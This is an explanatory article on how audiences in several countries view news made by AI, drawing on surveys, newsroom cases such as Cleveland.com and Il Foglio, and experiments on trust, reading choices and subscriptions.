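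People in Japan and Argentina were more positive about AI in most parts of the 2025 survey, so their smaller gaps may partly reflect their general view of AI. In Japan, 42% expected generative AI to make society better and 13% expected it to make society worse, compared with 20% and 49% in the UK.

Denmark does not fit this explanation. More Danes expected AI to make society better (36%) than worse (25%), but Denmark still had the second-largest comfort gap. Hope about AI in general evidently does not always extend to AI in news.

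The gap between comfort with human-made news and comfort with AI-made news depends on attitudes to both, so a large gap does not always mean strong discomfort with AI. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two countries are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. If 70% are comfortable with human-made news in one country and 40% in the other, the gaps are 60 and 30 points, although comfort with AI-made news is the same. Denmark's gap may be large partly because many Danes are comfortable with news made by human journalists.

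Japan's smaller gap could have a similar cause. On the question about society, 38% of Japanese respondents expected AI to make things neither better nor worse, the highest share in the six countries, where the average was 27%. If many Japanese respondents also chose a neutral answer for each way of making news, few would count as comfortable with any of them, and the gap would be narrow for that reason alone. Comparisons between countries are therefore safer when they give both percentages behind the gap.

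### Cheaper news that people trust less

The researchers also asked people how they expect news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight, to compare with news made entirely by a human journalist. The net score for each quality is the share who expect more of it minus the share who expect less. For example, if 50% expect the AI-made news to be cheaper to make and 11% expect it to be more expensive, the net score is +39.

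In 2025 the net scores, averaged across the core countries, were:

| Quality | Net score |
|---|---|
| Cheaper to make | +39 |
| Up to date | +22 |
| Easier to understand | +12 |
| Informative | +8 |
| Entertaining | +2 |
| Unbiased | +1 |
| Accurate | −2 |
| Distinctive | −4 |
| Relevant | −5 |
| Transparent | −8 |
| Trustworthy | −19 |

Simon and colleagues conclude that, to some extent, people expect AI to benefit publishers more than readers. But people's expectations are more mixed than that. They expect AI to lower costs, which helps publishers first, and to make news less trustworthy, which would hurt readers. They also expect it to make news more up to date and easier to understand, both of which benefit readers.

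Almost as many people expected AI to make news more accurate as expected it to make news less accurate, but those who expected less trustworthy news clearly outnumbered those who expected the opposite. If people distrusted AI-made news mainly because they expected errors, the two differences should have been more similar. Some respondents may think trustworthiness also includes good intentions, or having someone who answers for mistakes.

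A net score near zero can hide strong disagreement. A score of −2 could mean that 40% of people expect more accurate news and 42% expect less accurate news, or that almost everyone expects no difference. The average also hides differences between countries. In Japan and Argentina, people expected AI to improve most of these qualities, while in the UK they expected it to make many of them worse.

According to fg-zettelkasten, people in 2026 still expected AI to make news cheaper, but less transparent and less trustworthy. Opinions had become slightly stronger since 2024.

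In the 2026 survey, optimists outnumbered pessimists about the use of AI in science, health care and banking, and even by the AI companies themselves. Nielsen reports that pessimists outnumbered optimists for the news media, social media, governments and politicians. The gap was by far the largest for politicians, at 25 percentage points. In Norway, the gap for the news media was 12 points.

### Doubts about human checking

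News organisations often promise that a person will check what AI produces. In 2025, a third of respondents thought that editors always or often do so, 31% thought they sometimes do, 14% said rarely and 17% did not know.

Among people who strongly trusted the news in their country, 57% thought that editors always or often check AI output, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. Simon and colleagues see this gap as a warning to publishers that transparency about AI may not be enough, because people who distrust a news organisation may not believe what it says about its safeguards.

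These doubts may help explain why human oversight adds so little comfort. In 2026, 19% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, compared with 12% for news made entirely by AI. Oversight can reassure only people who believe it happens and is thorough, and "some human oversight" could mean anything from a line-by-line edit to a quick glance.

The differences between countries partly support this. In the UK, which had the largest comfort gap in 2025, 25% thought that editors regularly check AI output. The share was 42% in Japan and 44% in Argentina, the two countries with the smallest gaps. Denmark is again the exception, because its comfort gap was large even though belief in regular checking was above average. That belief had also risen more there since 2024 than in any other country, possibly because Danish publishers have promoted their responsible use of AI.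 With only six countries, this one exception leaves the relationship uncertain.

In 2025, 43% of people thought there would be large differences in how responsibly news organisations use AI, while 28% expected small ones. The two groups were about equal only in France, at 35% and 34%. But the comfort question is about news "in general", so a reader who would accept AI-made news from only one trusted newspaper has to give a single answer for all outlets.

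## Three views of what the result means for news organisations

News organisations could draw at least three conclusions from the survey. Journalists' unions say newsrooms should keep people in charge and tell readers so. Some editors already publish articles drafted by AI and expect readers to accept them if they are useful. Some researchers and media strategists think authorship matters less than control over access to news, because people increasingly get answers from AI companies instead of publishers.

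Some people hold parts of all three views. Simon, for example, thinks the comfort gap limits what audiences will accept for now, expects them to become more accepting, and warns publishers about AI answers.

### Keep people in charge and say so

Most people prefer news made by humans, and that preference has not weakened since 2024, although AI use has nearly tripled. A newsroom that follows this stated preference would let journalists lead and use AI only to support them. In the US, 43% are comfortable with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, but only 25% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. In a March 2026 blog post, *Should journalists use AI for writing?*, Simon interprets these figures as a sign that audiences will accept AI only up to a limit for now.

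The NewsGuild-CWA, a union with 27,000 members across North America, wants employers to respect that limit. In December 2025 it began a campaign called "News, Not Slop", after the common term for low-quality AI content. In the press release that opened the campaign, *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop* (2025), the union's president, Jon Schleuss, promises to win contracts that ensure "there's always a human behind the journalism".

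The campaign accepts some uses of AI. Mark Olalde, a ProPublica journalist on his union's bargaining committee, says in the same release that AI can support reporters but can't relate to the people in a story through lived experience. *Stand with NewsGuild-CWA Journalists and Demand News, Not Slop!*, an appeal to readers from New York City's labour council (NYC CLC), also accepts AI as a tool but objects to its use "without a human behind it". Unions have been negotiating over AI with the newspaper chain McClatchy since mid-2025, and nobody there has pushed for a complete ban, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

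The unions want a say in how employers use AI. At Politico, a union branch representing nearly 260 journalists won an arbitration case in 2025 after management introduced AI tools on its own, bypassing safeguards it had negotiated with the union. In Ohio, journalists at two newspapers withheld their bylines for 14 days in October 2026 because the papers' websites were adding an AI chatbot. Editor and Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns* quotes their union representative, Tawney Beans, as saying the chatbot's summaries "don't meet our standards as reporters".

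The argument from accountability does not depend on the unions' interest in protecting jobs, though that interest explains part of their position. Readers can't check most of what they read, so they rely on the newspaper to be able to explain, if someone challenges a story, who told the reporter what and why the editor believed it. An opinion writer at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, draws a strict rule from this: "Journalism is the product of a human mind."

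One can accept the argument without going that far. If an editor asks a language model why it included a claim, the model generates new text, which may sound convincing but is not a record of a phone call or a document. Somebody at the newspaper therefore has to know where the facts came from before the article appears. Human oversight is worth little if the person only reads the finished draft, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one.

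Accountability also requires that readers know whom to hold responsible. In September 2026 a reporter at Cleveland.com, the website of the Plain Dealer newspaper, accused the site of publishing an AI-generated article under her name without her knowledge. The site removed her name and kept the article. Its editor, Chris Quinn, blamed a miscommunication between editors. Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (2026) argued that readers could previously discount articles with an AI byline and trust those by a reporter they knew, but now have reason to doubt both.

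Judgement is another reason to keep people in charge. In The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026), Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of communication and computer science at Northwestern University, says that AI tools struggle to judge how credible a source is and what matters to a particular community. He worries that people in Cleveland will have a good sense of what happened but not of why it mattered.

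The commercial argument is based on the falling price of text. If AI can turn a press release into an article in seconds, every competitor can have the same article, and few readers will pay for it. A publisher can still charge for things competitors can't easily copy, such as an exclusive interview or reporting by someone who has covered the same town hall for ten years.

Local broadcasters make a similar argument. One Cleveland television station, whose policy lets AI enhance its news but not create it, expects its connection to the community to keep drawing viewers. The station told WYSU (2026), an Ohio public radio station, that it matters to viewers that "real people who really live here" do the reporting. National publishers also want readers to seek them out by name. In the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO*, experts from Axios, the Guardian and The Athletic explain why a brand's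 authority now matters more than chasing traffic.

AI companies may also compete with publishers for household budgets. According to fg-zettelkasten, 18% of respondents in the 2026 survey had paid access to AI, the same share as had paid access to news. A newspaper that offers AI-written summaries is selling something many of these people already get from ChatGPT.

This view includes telling readers about human reporting, because it can be a selling point only if they know about it and believe it. Poynter (2024) reported that people in focus groups it held with the University of Minnesota largely wanted news organisations to tell them when they use AI. They also worried about journalists' jobs and publishers' motives. A publisher can address both worries by using AI only to support its reporters and explaining how it does so. Using AI mainly to cut staff would confirm them.

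### Readers will accept what is useful

Many people who say they are uncomfortable with AI-made news already take AI answers on other subjects, mainly because they are quick and easy to get. According to fg-zettelkasten, 49% of respondents had also come across an AI feature on a news site or app. Editors who use AI to draft articles expect readers to judge those articles as they judge AI answers, by whether they help.

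They can also point out that the survey question covered AI-made news "in general" and didn't specify an alternative. Residents of a suburb that no longer has a reporter may have to choose between an AI-drafted account of the school board meeting and no account. Someone who would prefer a journalist's article might still read the AI-drafted one.

Simon argues that the reporter who also writes is a fairly modern idea. For much of the twentieth century, many newspaper reporters phoned in their notes to a rewrite desk, where other journalists turned them into articles. On this view, AI takes over a job that readers rarely noticed when people did it.

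Gina Chua, director of the Tow-Knight Center, a journalism research centre in New York, thinks AI is a better editor than writer but can plausibly write simple stories. Kiko Llaneras, a data journalist at El País whom Simon quotes, goes further, arguing that journalists who try hard can use AI to make their work deeper, more accurate and clearer. He adds that most readers want clear writing and practical information, while many journalists insist on elaborate prose.

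#### Cleveland.com

Quinn has put this view into practice on a large scale. His newsroom had about 400 employees in the late 1990s and 71 in early 2026. He told The Washington Post that he sees no reason to keep AI from work it can handle, with people doing the rest.

In January 2026 Quinn opened an AI rewrite desk. Reporters gather the facts and send their notes and quotes to the desk's editor, Joshua Newman. He prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to write a draft, which he checks before the reporter does. In a letter to readers, partly reprinted in The Lamp, Quinn promised that "Reporters get the final say." The desk mostly produces short, simple stories from three suburban counties, restoring some of the coverage the paper lost when it closed most of its local offices. Other AI tools transcribe government meetings, search municipal websites for leads and turn the staff's podcasts into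 articles.

Accounts differ on what readers learn about the use of AI. The Washington Post found a note at the bottom of each AI-drafted article saying that AI tools had assisted and staff had reviewed the result. But according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), such articles carry only the reporter's byline unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release, in which case the reporter shares it with the "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the paper's owner. Quinn compares AI to Microsoft Excel, whose use the paper never disclosed. Both accounts could be accurate, in which case a reader who stops halfway through an article would often see only a person's name.

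Quinn says that not having to write articles frees about one working day a week for each reporter, which they spend on interviews and meeting sources. He also says that AI is already improving the paper's finances and helping it keep staff, and that readers have responded mostly well. The articles made from podcasts had more than 10 million page views in 2025. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the rewrite desk, acknowledged in February that the AI sometimes makes things up, most often quotes, but said that none of these errors had been published.

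But four current and former staff journalists told The Washington Post that the growing reliance on AI had damaged quality and morale. One said that AI-generated stories appeared with few safeguards, which Quinn disputes. Despite the criticism, the site added AI-generated videos with a talking building as a mascot two months after the rewrite desk drew national attention, and Poynter reported more criticism.

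Quinn is not the only editor to meet resistance among staff. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting arm, and WAN-IFRA, a publishers' association, surveyed 448 people in newsrooms across 86 countries, most of them in leading positions. In *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, an article produced with FT Strategies, Mayhew (2026) reports that 52% named cultural resistance or scepticism as a barrier to wider use of AI, while 61% named a lack of technical skills.

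#### Il Foglio

Claudio Cerasa, the editor of the Italian daily Il Foglio, published a four-page daily supplement for a month from 18 March 2025. ChatGPT wrote everything in it, including the headlines and quotes. Each issue was to have around 22 articles and three editorials, according to The Fix.

The staff discussed ideas at a midday meeting, and Cerasa then wrote prompts that set the topic, length, tone and editorial line. In Il Foglio's *A one-month experiment* (2025), Cerasa and the AI interview each other, and he lists its mistakes. The AI invented antisemitic incidents and relied on old bestseller lists. It also kept writing as if Donald Trump were still campaigning, probably because its training data ended before he took office. Cerasa sometimes left small errors in print to show readers what AI gets wrong, but asked for a new version when an article departed from the paper's politics.

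CJR's *The Experiment* (2025) reports that Cerasa dropped articles with too many errors and never refined the others, but by his own account he usually asked for two or three drafts. Even a newspaper sold as entirely AI-made depended on an editor who chose the subjects, set the opinions and rejected drafts. Survey respondents asked about news made "entirely by AI" may have imagined much less human involvement.

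Every article in the supplement appeared without a byline and with a note that AI had written it. A year earlier, Cerasa had hidden AI-written articles among ordinary ones and offered a subscription and a bottle of champagne to readers who found them all. Some readers picked articles that journalists had written.

Cerasa reports that newsstand sales rose 60% on the first day. In The News International's *Italian newspaper gives free rein to AI, admires its irony*, he calls the trial a big success and says he will also use AI occasionally for subjects that his staff of 22 don't know well. He found a daily edition too exhausting and replaced it with a weekly one. In September 2026, Il Foglio's website still listed a section for it in the menu above Bucci's science column, *Per liberarci della scienza marcia occorre ancora più scienza* (2026).

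Euronews reported that Cerasa told his readers AI can be neither fought nor hidden. But he concluded that it can't break a story, find a source or argue with an editor. If every newspaper one day has the same AI tools, he expects ideas and personal points of view to set them apart. This is close to the unions' commercial argument, although Cerasa uses it to reassure journalists who fear AI. In *A crazy week of "Il Foglio AI"* (2025), he writes that AI threatens only those who do not bet on creativity.

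Both newspapers' results come from their own editors, and neither editor has reported comparing AI-drafted articles with ordinary ones on the same subjects. Worldwide publicity probably explains much of Il Foglio's first-day sales. Cleveland.com's page views show that people opened the articles made from podcasts, but not whether they noticed how the paper had made them or would pay for more.

### Access matters more than authorship

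Suppose a reporter sits through a four-hour council meeting and learns that the town will close a school. The newspaper publishes a carefully edited article, produced without AI. A parent then asks a chatbot which schools are closing, reads its two-sentence answer and never visits the newspaper's site. The newspaper has kept people in charge, as its readers wanted, but has gained nothing from this reader.

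Simon argues that AI answers create four difficulties for publishers, which Abu-Fadel lists as discovery, brand attribution, data collection and monetisation. In the example, the AI company's system determines whether the parent comes across the newspaper's reporting. The parent may not notice whose reporting it is, even if the answer names the newspaper. The AI company learns what the parent wanted to know and what follow-up questions they asked, and it collects any subscription fee.

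Search engines and social media also stand between publishers and readers, but they mostly send people on to articles. Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, considers AI systems fundamentally different because they interpret an article and rewrite it as an answer, so people never need to leave it for the original. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, an essay published by the Reuters Institute, Fang says this gives AI something like an editor's power. An AI system may use one sentence of a 2,000-word essay, or only its meaning.

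Fang expects text to become so easy to produce and so plentiful that people will need machines to find their way through it. Those machines would then become the main readers of what publishers put out, and the article would become optional, because a machine could present the same information in any form. Companies would then compete less for people's attention and more for knowledge of their intentions. A long conversation with an AI about whether to buy a flat reveals much more about a person than a click on a headline about mortgages, and the AI company keeps that information.

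In this market, Fang expects money to go to premium brands with a direct relationship to their audience and to very large suppliers of cheap, basic information. Most publishers are between these two groups, and Fang thinks their prospects are the worst.

Other people who advise news organisations also worry about bargaining power. Chua and Adiel Kaplan wrote a Tow-Knight Center report after a year of discussions about news and AI. The report describes "a fundamental reordering of societal information infrastructure", a phrase quoted in *Welcome to the Intention Economy* (Wilson-Beales, 2026). Ben Werdmuller, who took part in the discussions, notes in *News will be intermediated by AI. What's next?* (2026) that most newsrooms belong to what the report calls the creation layer, which supplies the information behind AI answers and has the least leverage. Werdmuller recommends shared, open infrastructure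 and rules that let people take their data from one service to another, so that neither publishers nor readers depend on a single company.

Martin Schori, who used to lead editorial AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, raises a similar concern in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. He asks how journalism can stay relevant when a language model can reduce almost any article to three bullet points, a question that a rule about who writes the article does not answer.

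Publishers could still be paid for supplying information, but nobody has settled how. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, writes that the large licensing deals between AI companies and publishers appear to be slowing. Some AI companies have started paying when an answer uses a publisher's content, although how to measure its value is still an open question. Pachal argues that publishers also deserve a fee for the library of content behind the answers. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, reported that Google has accepted the need for a new "value exchange" with publishers and is exploring new kinds of AI partnership.

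Publishers may have some time to negotiate. In a passage quoted by GIJN, the investigative journalism network, the Digital News Report says there is "a small window of opportunity" to decide whether AI platforms should have access to publishers' content, because people have taken up chatbots for news more slowly than for other purposes. Nielsen observes that AI is also taking use away from search engines. This makes the timing harder to judge, since today's dominant search companies may not be the ones publishers depend on in a few years.

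#### Time saved and stories added

Simon also doubts that AI drafting will improve journalism much, even if readers come to accept it. He compares it to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient engines made coal power cheaper, so people used more coal. If AI makes stories cheaper to produce, he expects news organisations to use the savings to produce more stories rather than to improve quality.

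Suppose a routine story takes a reporter four hours and AI cuts this to two. (These numbers are invented.) In a 40-hour week, the reporter can write the usual 10 stories and spend the other 20 hours on interviews and documents, or write 20 stories and have no time left. Writing more stories brings in more page views this week, while the extra reporting may lead to an important story in three months, or to nothing. Simon thinks competition pushes many newsrooms towards writing more stories, although he stresses that they could choose otherwise.

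Cleveland.com provides evidence for both outcomes. Atassi says the rewrite desk's reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained a day in the field. But The Washington Post reported that reporters covering the suburban counties now have to file four stories a day with AI's help. The rewrite desk was itself partly a response to an earlier set of AI tools, which, according to CJR, had turned up so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

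Publishing more stories is also a poor way to gain bargaining power. Simon, following Nielsen, describes most news as generic, easy to replace and of little value to the public. An AI system needs only one source for a routine fact, so rewriting more press releases gives AI companies no new reason to pay a publisher. Fang warns that publishers who use AI to produce text more efficiently may make text lose value faster.

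#### Why the change may be good

Fang accepts that the old business model is dying but thinks the market for what journalists do may grow. Millions of people can open a city budget or a public health study, but few can make much use of it. AI can translate it, explain it and apply it to one person's situation. It can also make coverage affordable in languages with few speakers and on subjects that could never bring in enough revenue to pay a reporter. Some of this replaces existing news use, but Fang thinks much of it meets needs that no publisher could serve before.

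To benefit, publishers would have to sell their ability to find, verify and explain information, as well as finished articles. Fang's example is iTromsø, a Norwegian newspaper with an editorial staff of 25. It used statistical analysis to test whether short-term rentals raise housing prices, and published its assumptions and the uncertainty along with the results. Fang imagines the same analysis running continuously in many cities, so that a renter in Barcelona, a policymaker in Lisbon and an AI assistant could all use it.

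Fang admits that such a product may never exist, and notes that established companies rarely capture the growth when an information revolution changes their market. People could therefore become better informed while many newspapers close. That would be good for the public only if somebody still paid for the reporting the answers depend on.

### Where the views part

All three views leave room for both AI and journalists. They disagree on four questions that evidence can help to answer.

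- **Do readers act on their discomfort?** The unions' commercial argument needs people to avoid AI-made news or to pay more for human reporting. Quinn's plans depend on readers continuing to read articles that they might object to in a survey.
- **Do AI labels help?** Those who want newsrooms to tell readers about AI expect openness to earn trust. But Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* warns that people may respond differently to labels and human checks than they say they will. If a label makes readers trust a carefully checked article less, honest publishers pay a price that others avoid.
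- **Will the discomfort fade?** A lasting preference would justify building a business around human-made news. If people adapt, as Simon expects, that advantage could disappear within a few years.
- **Do AI answers serve people well enough?** Fang's hopes depend on answers that are accurate and that leave publishers with enough income to keep reporting. If the answers are often wrong, people have a reason to return to publishers, provided that they notice the errors.

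## Whether readers act on their stated discomfort

Only 12% of people in the nine-country survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, but they answered without seeing an article. Experiments suggest that discomfort affects what people do, though less than the 12% implies. Readers rate AI-written articles as highly as journalists' articles when they don't know the origin, but tend to choose the journalist's article once they do. It is still unknown whether they would cancel a subscription over AI-written news.

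### Why an answer and a choice can differ

Survey respondents reported how they feel about a way of making news, but in daily life they choose between particular articles, with limited time and money. They can say they are uncomfortable without changing what they read, while acting on that discomfort means giving up an article or finding another newspaper.

People can also tell a pollster that human reporters matter and never pay for a newspaper, which is a problem for the unions' hope that human reporting will sell.

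Readers also can't avoid AI-written articles that they don't recognise. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) detected AI use in 9.1% of recent newspaper articles. Someone who read 20 articles drawn at random from such a mix would have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.909²⁰) of reading at least one with AI use. We can't infer from that person's loyalty to the newspaper whether they accept AI.

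People can doubt the accuracy of AI answers and still use them because they are convenient. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews that Northwestern University researchers conducted with 20 people. All 20 preferred using AI to going directly to a publisher for information, although they knew the answers were imperfect. Participants in these interviews and in a separate set with 53 people liked avoiding the ads and paywalls on publishers' sites. These samples are too small to show how common it is for people to keep using a source they doubt.

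Researchers have tested how readers rate an article without knowing who wrote it, whether they choose it or keep reading once they know, and whether they come back or pay.

### Ratings when readers don't know the origin

In May 2024, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues tested 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland for *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024, earlier titled *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*). Each participant read two excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. One group read articles from the website of SRF, the public broadcaster. Another read versions of the same articles that ChatGPT had rewritten, and a third read articles that ChatGPT had written from only the headline and opening summary.

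Participants rated the excerpts from 1 to 5 for credibility, readability and expertise (which covered qualities such as clarity and coherence). The three groups gave almost the same ratings. The differences ranged from −0.05 to 0.11 in Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small. A further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

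This supports editors such as Quinn, who expect readers to judge an AI-drafted article by what it offers them. If the Swiss are reluctant to read AI-made news, poor writing is probably not the reason. The experiment used the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, and newer models are unlikely to write worse.

The same result should also worry those editors, because it suggests that readers won't notice when an article has no reporting behind it. When ChatGPT had only a headline and a summary, it had to fill in the rest without any reporting, and readers found the articles just as credible. Readers had no way to check the facts, so they were judging whether the text seemed fair and objective. Equal ratings therefore don't show that the articles were equally accurate.

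Professionals may be more critical of AI writing than the public. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), people compared pairs of literary excerpts, one by an expert writer and one by AI. When the AI worked from prompts alone, 516 college-educated readers favoured its text for writing quality, choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons depending on the model. The 28 readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human text. Literary prose is very different from news reporting, but the split gives editors a reason not to assume that readers share a newsroom's dislike of AI prose. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another, so their average preference doesn't reflect a shared taste.

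### Choices once readers know

After the ratings, Gilardi and colleagues told participants how their excerpts had been produced and asked whether they wanted to continue reading. People who had read AI text were more willing to continue than those who had read journalists' text, by 0.57 points on the five-point scale for rewritten articles and 0.70 for fully generated ones (*d* = 0.53 and 0.61).

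Gilardi and colleagues think much of this apparent comfort may be curiosity, since participants had just learned something surprising and may have wanted to look for signs of AI. They were no more willing to read AI-generated news in future than the group that had read journalists' work, although the sample was too small to rule out a slight increase. A general reluctance seems to persist after one good experience. In a 2023 Swiss survey that the researchers cite, 55% would read news made with AI's help and 29% would read news made entirely by AI, while 84% would prefer news made without AI.

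In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (2025), Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues told people which articles were attributed to AI before they chose between them. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts with news headlines. The posts varied in outlet, author, political slant, topic and number of likes. Any headline could appear under a journalist's name or with a note that AI had generated the article, so differences in the writing can't explain the results. Half the respondents picked the article they would rather read, and the other half picked the one they found more trustworthy.

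People were 10 percentage points more likely to pick a post as the one they wanted to read when it named a human author instead of AI, and 11 points more likely to pick it as the one they trusted more. Posts that named no author also did better than posts that named AI.

The researchers included an invented outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published without human involvement. Respondents chose to read its posts 45% of the time, compared with 58% for outlets that shared their politics and 42% for outlets from the opposing side. A Democrat, for example, was about as likely to choose AI News as Fox News. Even respondents who trusted AI in general rated AI news no better than news from the other side.

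The 45% is much higher than the 12% who are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, but the two figures are hard to compare. Respondents had to choose one of two posts, and some who picked AI News might have scrolled past both in real life. Choosing a post also didn't commit them to reading an article.

The Swiss and American results differ partly because Gilardi's participants had already started an article and had nothing else to read, while Zoizner and colleagues always offered an alternative. A social media feed is more like the American experiment. This gives the unions some support, because a newspaper that openly names AI as the author will probably lose some readers to a competitor that names a journalist. A suburban school board meeting that only one newspaper covers is closer to the Swiss case. The number of readers a newspaper loses by drafting a story with AI may therefore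 depend on how much competition the story has, although neither experiment tested this directly.

### Trust, advertising and payment

People often judge a news outlet before they see any of its articles. In *AI in the Newsroom*, Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025) studied this with 1,261 people in Germany aged 18 to 60. In October 2023, participants read short descriptions of two news products that were supposedly about to launch, one covering politics and the other entertainment. Half the participants read that trained journalists would create all the content, and half read that generative AI would.

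| Average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 | Journalists | Generative AI | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet | 4.29 | 3.87 | 0.36 |
| Would use it despite advertising | 3.43 | 2.98 | 0.27 |
| Would pay for it | 2.52 | 2.39 | 0.08 (not significant) |

A *d* of 0.36 is a modest effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about journalists would show more trust about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The loss of trust was larger for the political outlet than for the entertainment one.

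The results for trust and advertising support the unions' warning that AI can damage a newspaper's business. The payment result doesn't, but it is weak evidence against the warning because hardly anyone wanted to pay for an unknown outlet, whoever wrote the articles, so the average had little room to fall. In Switzerland, fög (2023), a research centre at the University of Zurich, also found that few people were willing to pay for journalism created entirely by AI. An established newspaper has subscribers to lose, and neither result shows how many of them would cancel.

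Nanz and colleagues measured only what people said they would do with fictional outlets. Measuring actual visits and payments requires a newspaper's own records.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Campante, Durante and colleagues had access to such records for *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026). One of them works at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones AI had generated. The other quiz used similar pictures and asked which countries they were taken in.

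The AI quiz was meant to show readers how hard it is to spot a fake, and they got only 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the country quiz. People may therefore have reacted to doing badly rather than to learning about AI. The researchers found no sign of such a reaction within the country quiz, where people who found the questions hard later behaved much like those who found them easy.

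Right after the quiz, concern about misinformation was 0.31 standard deviations higher among those who had taken the AI version. Their trust in the news outlets and platforms in the survey was lower by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations (0.1 in the 2025 working paper by Campante and colleagues). Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by only 0.02 points from 2.9 out of 3.

The researchers also tracked about 6,000 of the participants' visits to the newspaper's site. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited 2.5% more often than the comparison group. Only people who already read the newspaper heavily visited more, and the effect faded within a couple of weeks.

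The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of people still subscribing was a little over 1 percentage point higher in the AI quiz group, where about a third fewer had cancelled. With roughly 3,000 people in each group, that is a difference of about 35 subscribers. Given the standard error, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 points, so retention fairly clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers estimate that the better retention would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

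The quiz lowered participants' reported trust and did not change their stated willingness to pay for news, but readers visited more and cancelled less. A survey alone would have missed this benefit to the newspaper.

#### Why trust and visits moved in opposite directions

People choose a newspaper based on how it compares with the alternatives as well as how much they trust it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader expects 2 in 100 pictures to be fake in the newspaper and 10 in 100 on social media. After the quiz, the reader expects 4 in the newspaper and 30 on social media. The reader trusts the newspaper less, but now expects to avoid 26 fakes per 100 pictures by choosing it over social media, up from 8.

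Campante and colleagues put this into a simple model in which readers want accurate information and every source contains some noise. AI fakes add an amount of noise Δ to an ordinary source. An outlet that can check its material suffers only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Its lead over the ordinary source therefore grows by

Δ − αΔ = (1 − α)Δ.

With α = 0.2, the lead grows by 80% of the added noise. With α = 1, checking is useless, the lead stays the same and demand for the newspaper falls. In an article reproduced in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, Campante describes the underlying idea as an economist's hunch that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable".

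The survey answers fit this explanation fairly well. Trust in the tabloid Bild and in Instagram fell by more than twice as many points as trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Trust in TikTok fell about as much as trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, but trust in TikTok was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

#### What it means for AI drafting

The experiment supports publishers who want to compete on reliability, and the unions can reasonably cite it. But the quiz was about fake pictures in general and did not mention AI use by the newspaper. Readers rewarded a source they trusted to tell real from fake, which is not quite the same as rewarding human authorship. They might stay just as loyal if they believed that editors checked every AI draft thoroughly, but if the drafts made them doubt the checking, α would rise and the newspaper would lose its advantage.

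The result also fits Fang's expectation that premium brands with a direct relationship to their readers will do best. Publishers whose readers mostly find them through search or social media have less reason for hope, since occasional readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung did not respond.

A larger experiment at the same newspaper took place in autumn 2025. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the researchers planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. They would email one group an article and quiz about spotting fake videos, email another an ordinary article, and send the rest nothing. The registry lists no results yet. The experiment should give a more precise estimate of the effect on subscriptions, but like the earlier one, it concerns fakes rather than AI-drafted news.

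To test the unions' commercial argument directly, a newspaper that uses AI drafting would have to tell a random half of its subscribers that it does, then count cancellations in both halves for a year or more. Few publishers are likely to volunteer, because telling subscribers could lead some of them to cancel.

### Accepting an AI answer is a different choice

One could object that people show they accept AI-made news by asking chatbots about other things, and that this behaviour is better evidence than their survey answers. In the survey, 38% had used AI to get information in the past week. If only 12% are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, at least about 26% of respondents must have used AI for information without saying they were comfortable with such news.

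The survey asked separately about using AI to find information and using it to produce news because they are different choices. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to appeal a parking fine has chosen both the tool and the question, and can ask again if the answer seems wrong. Newspaper readers have usually chosen the newspaper, and they expect its staff to know where the facts in an article came from. Abu-Fadel draws a similar distinction between using AI as a tool for finding information and letting it create news without people.

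The figures on AI use for news are consistent with readers' stated discomfort. Only 9% use AI for news, fewer than the 12% who are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, so all of those users could be among the comfortable 12%.

People who get news from chatbots often still rely on journalists indirectly. Some of the 20 people in the Northwestern interviews looked for outlets such as CNN among an answer's sources and trusted the answer because of them, often without clicking. They would have less reason to trust it if they thought CNN's reporting was also produced by AI. According to Columbia Journalism Review, participants also kept using established outlets for deeper research and important stories, and the 53 people in the other interviews saw chatbots as a supplement to reporting.

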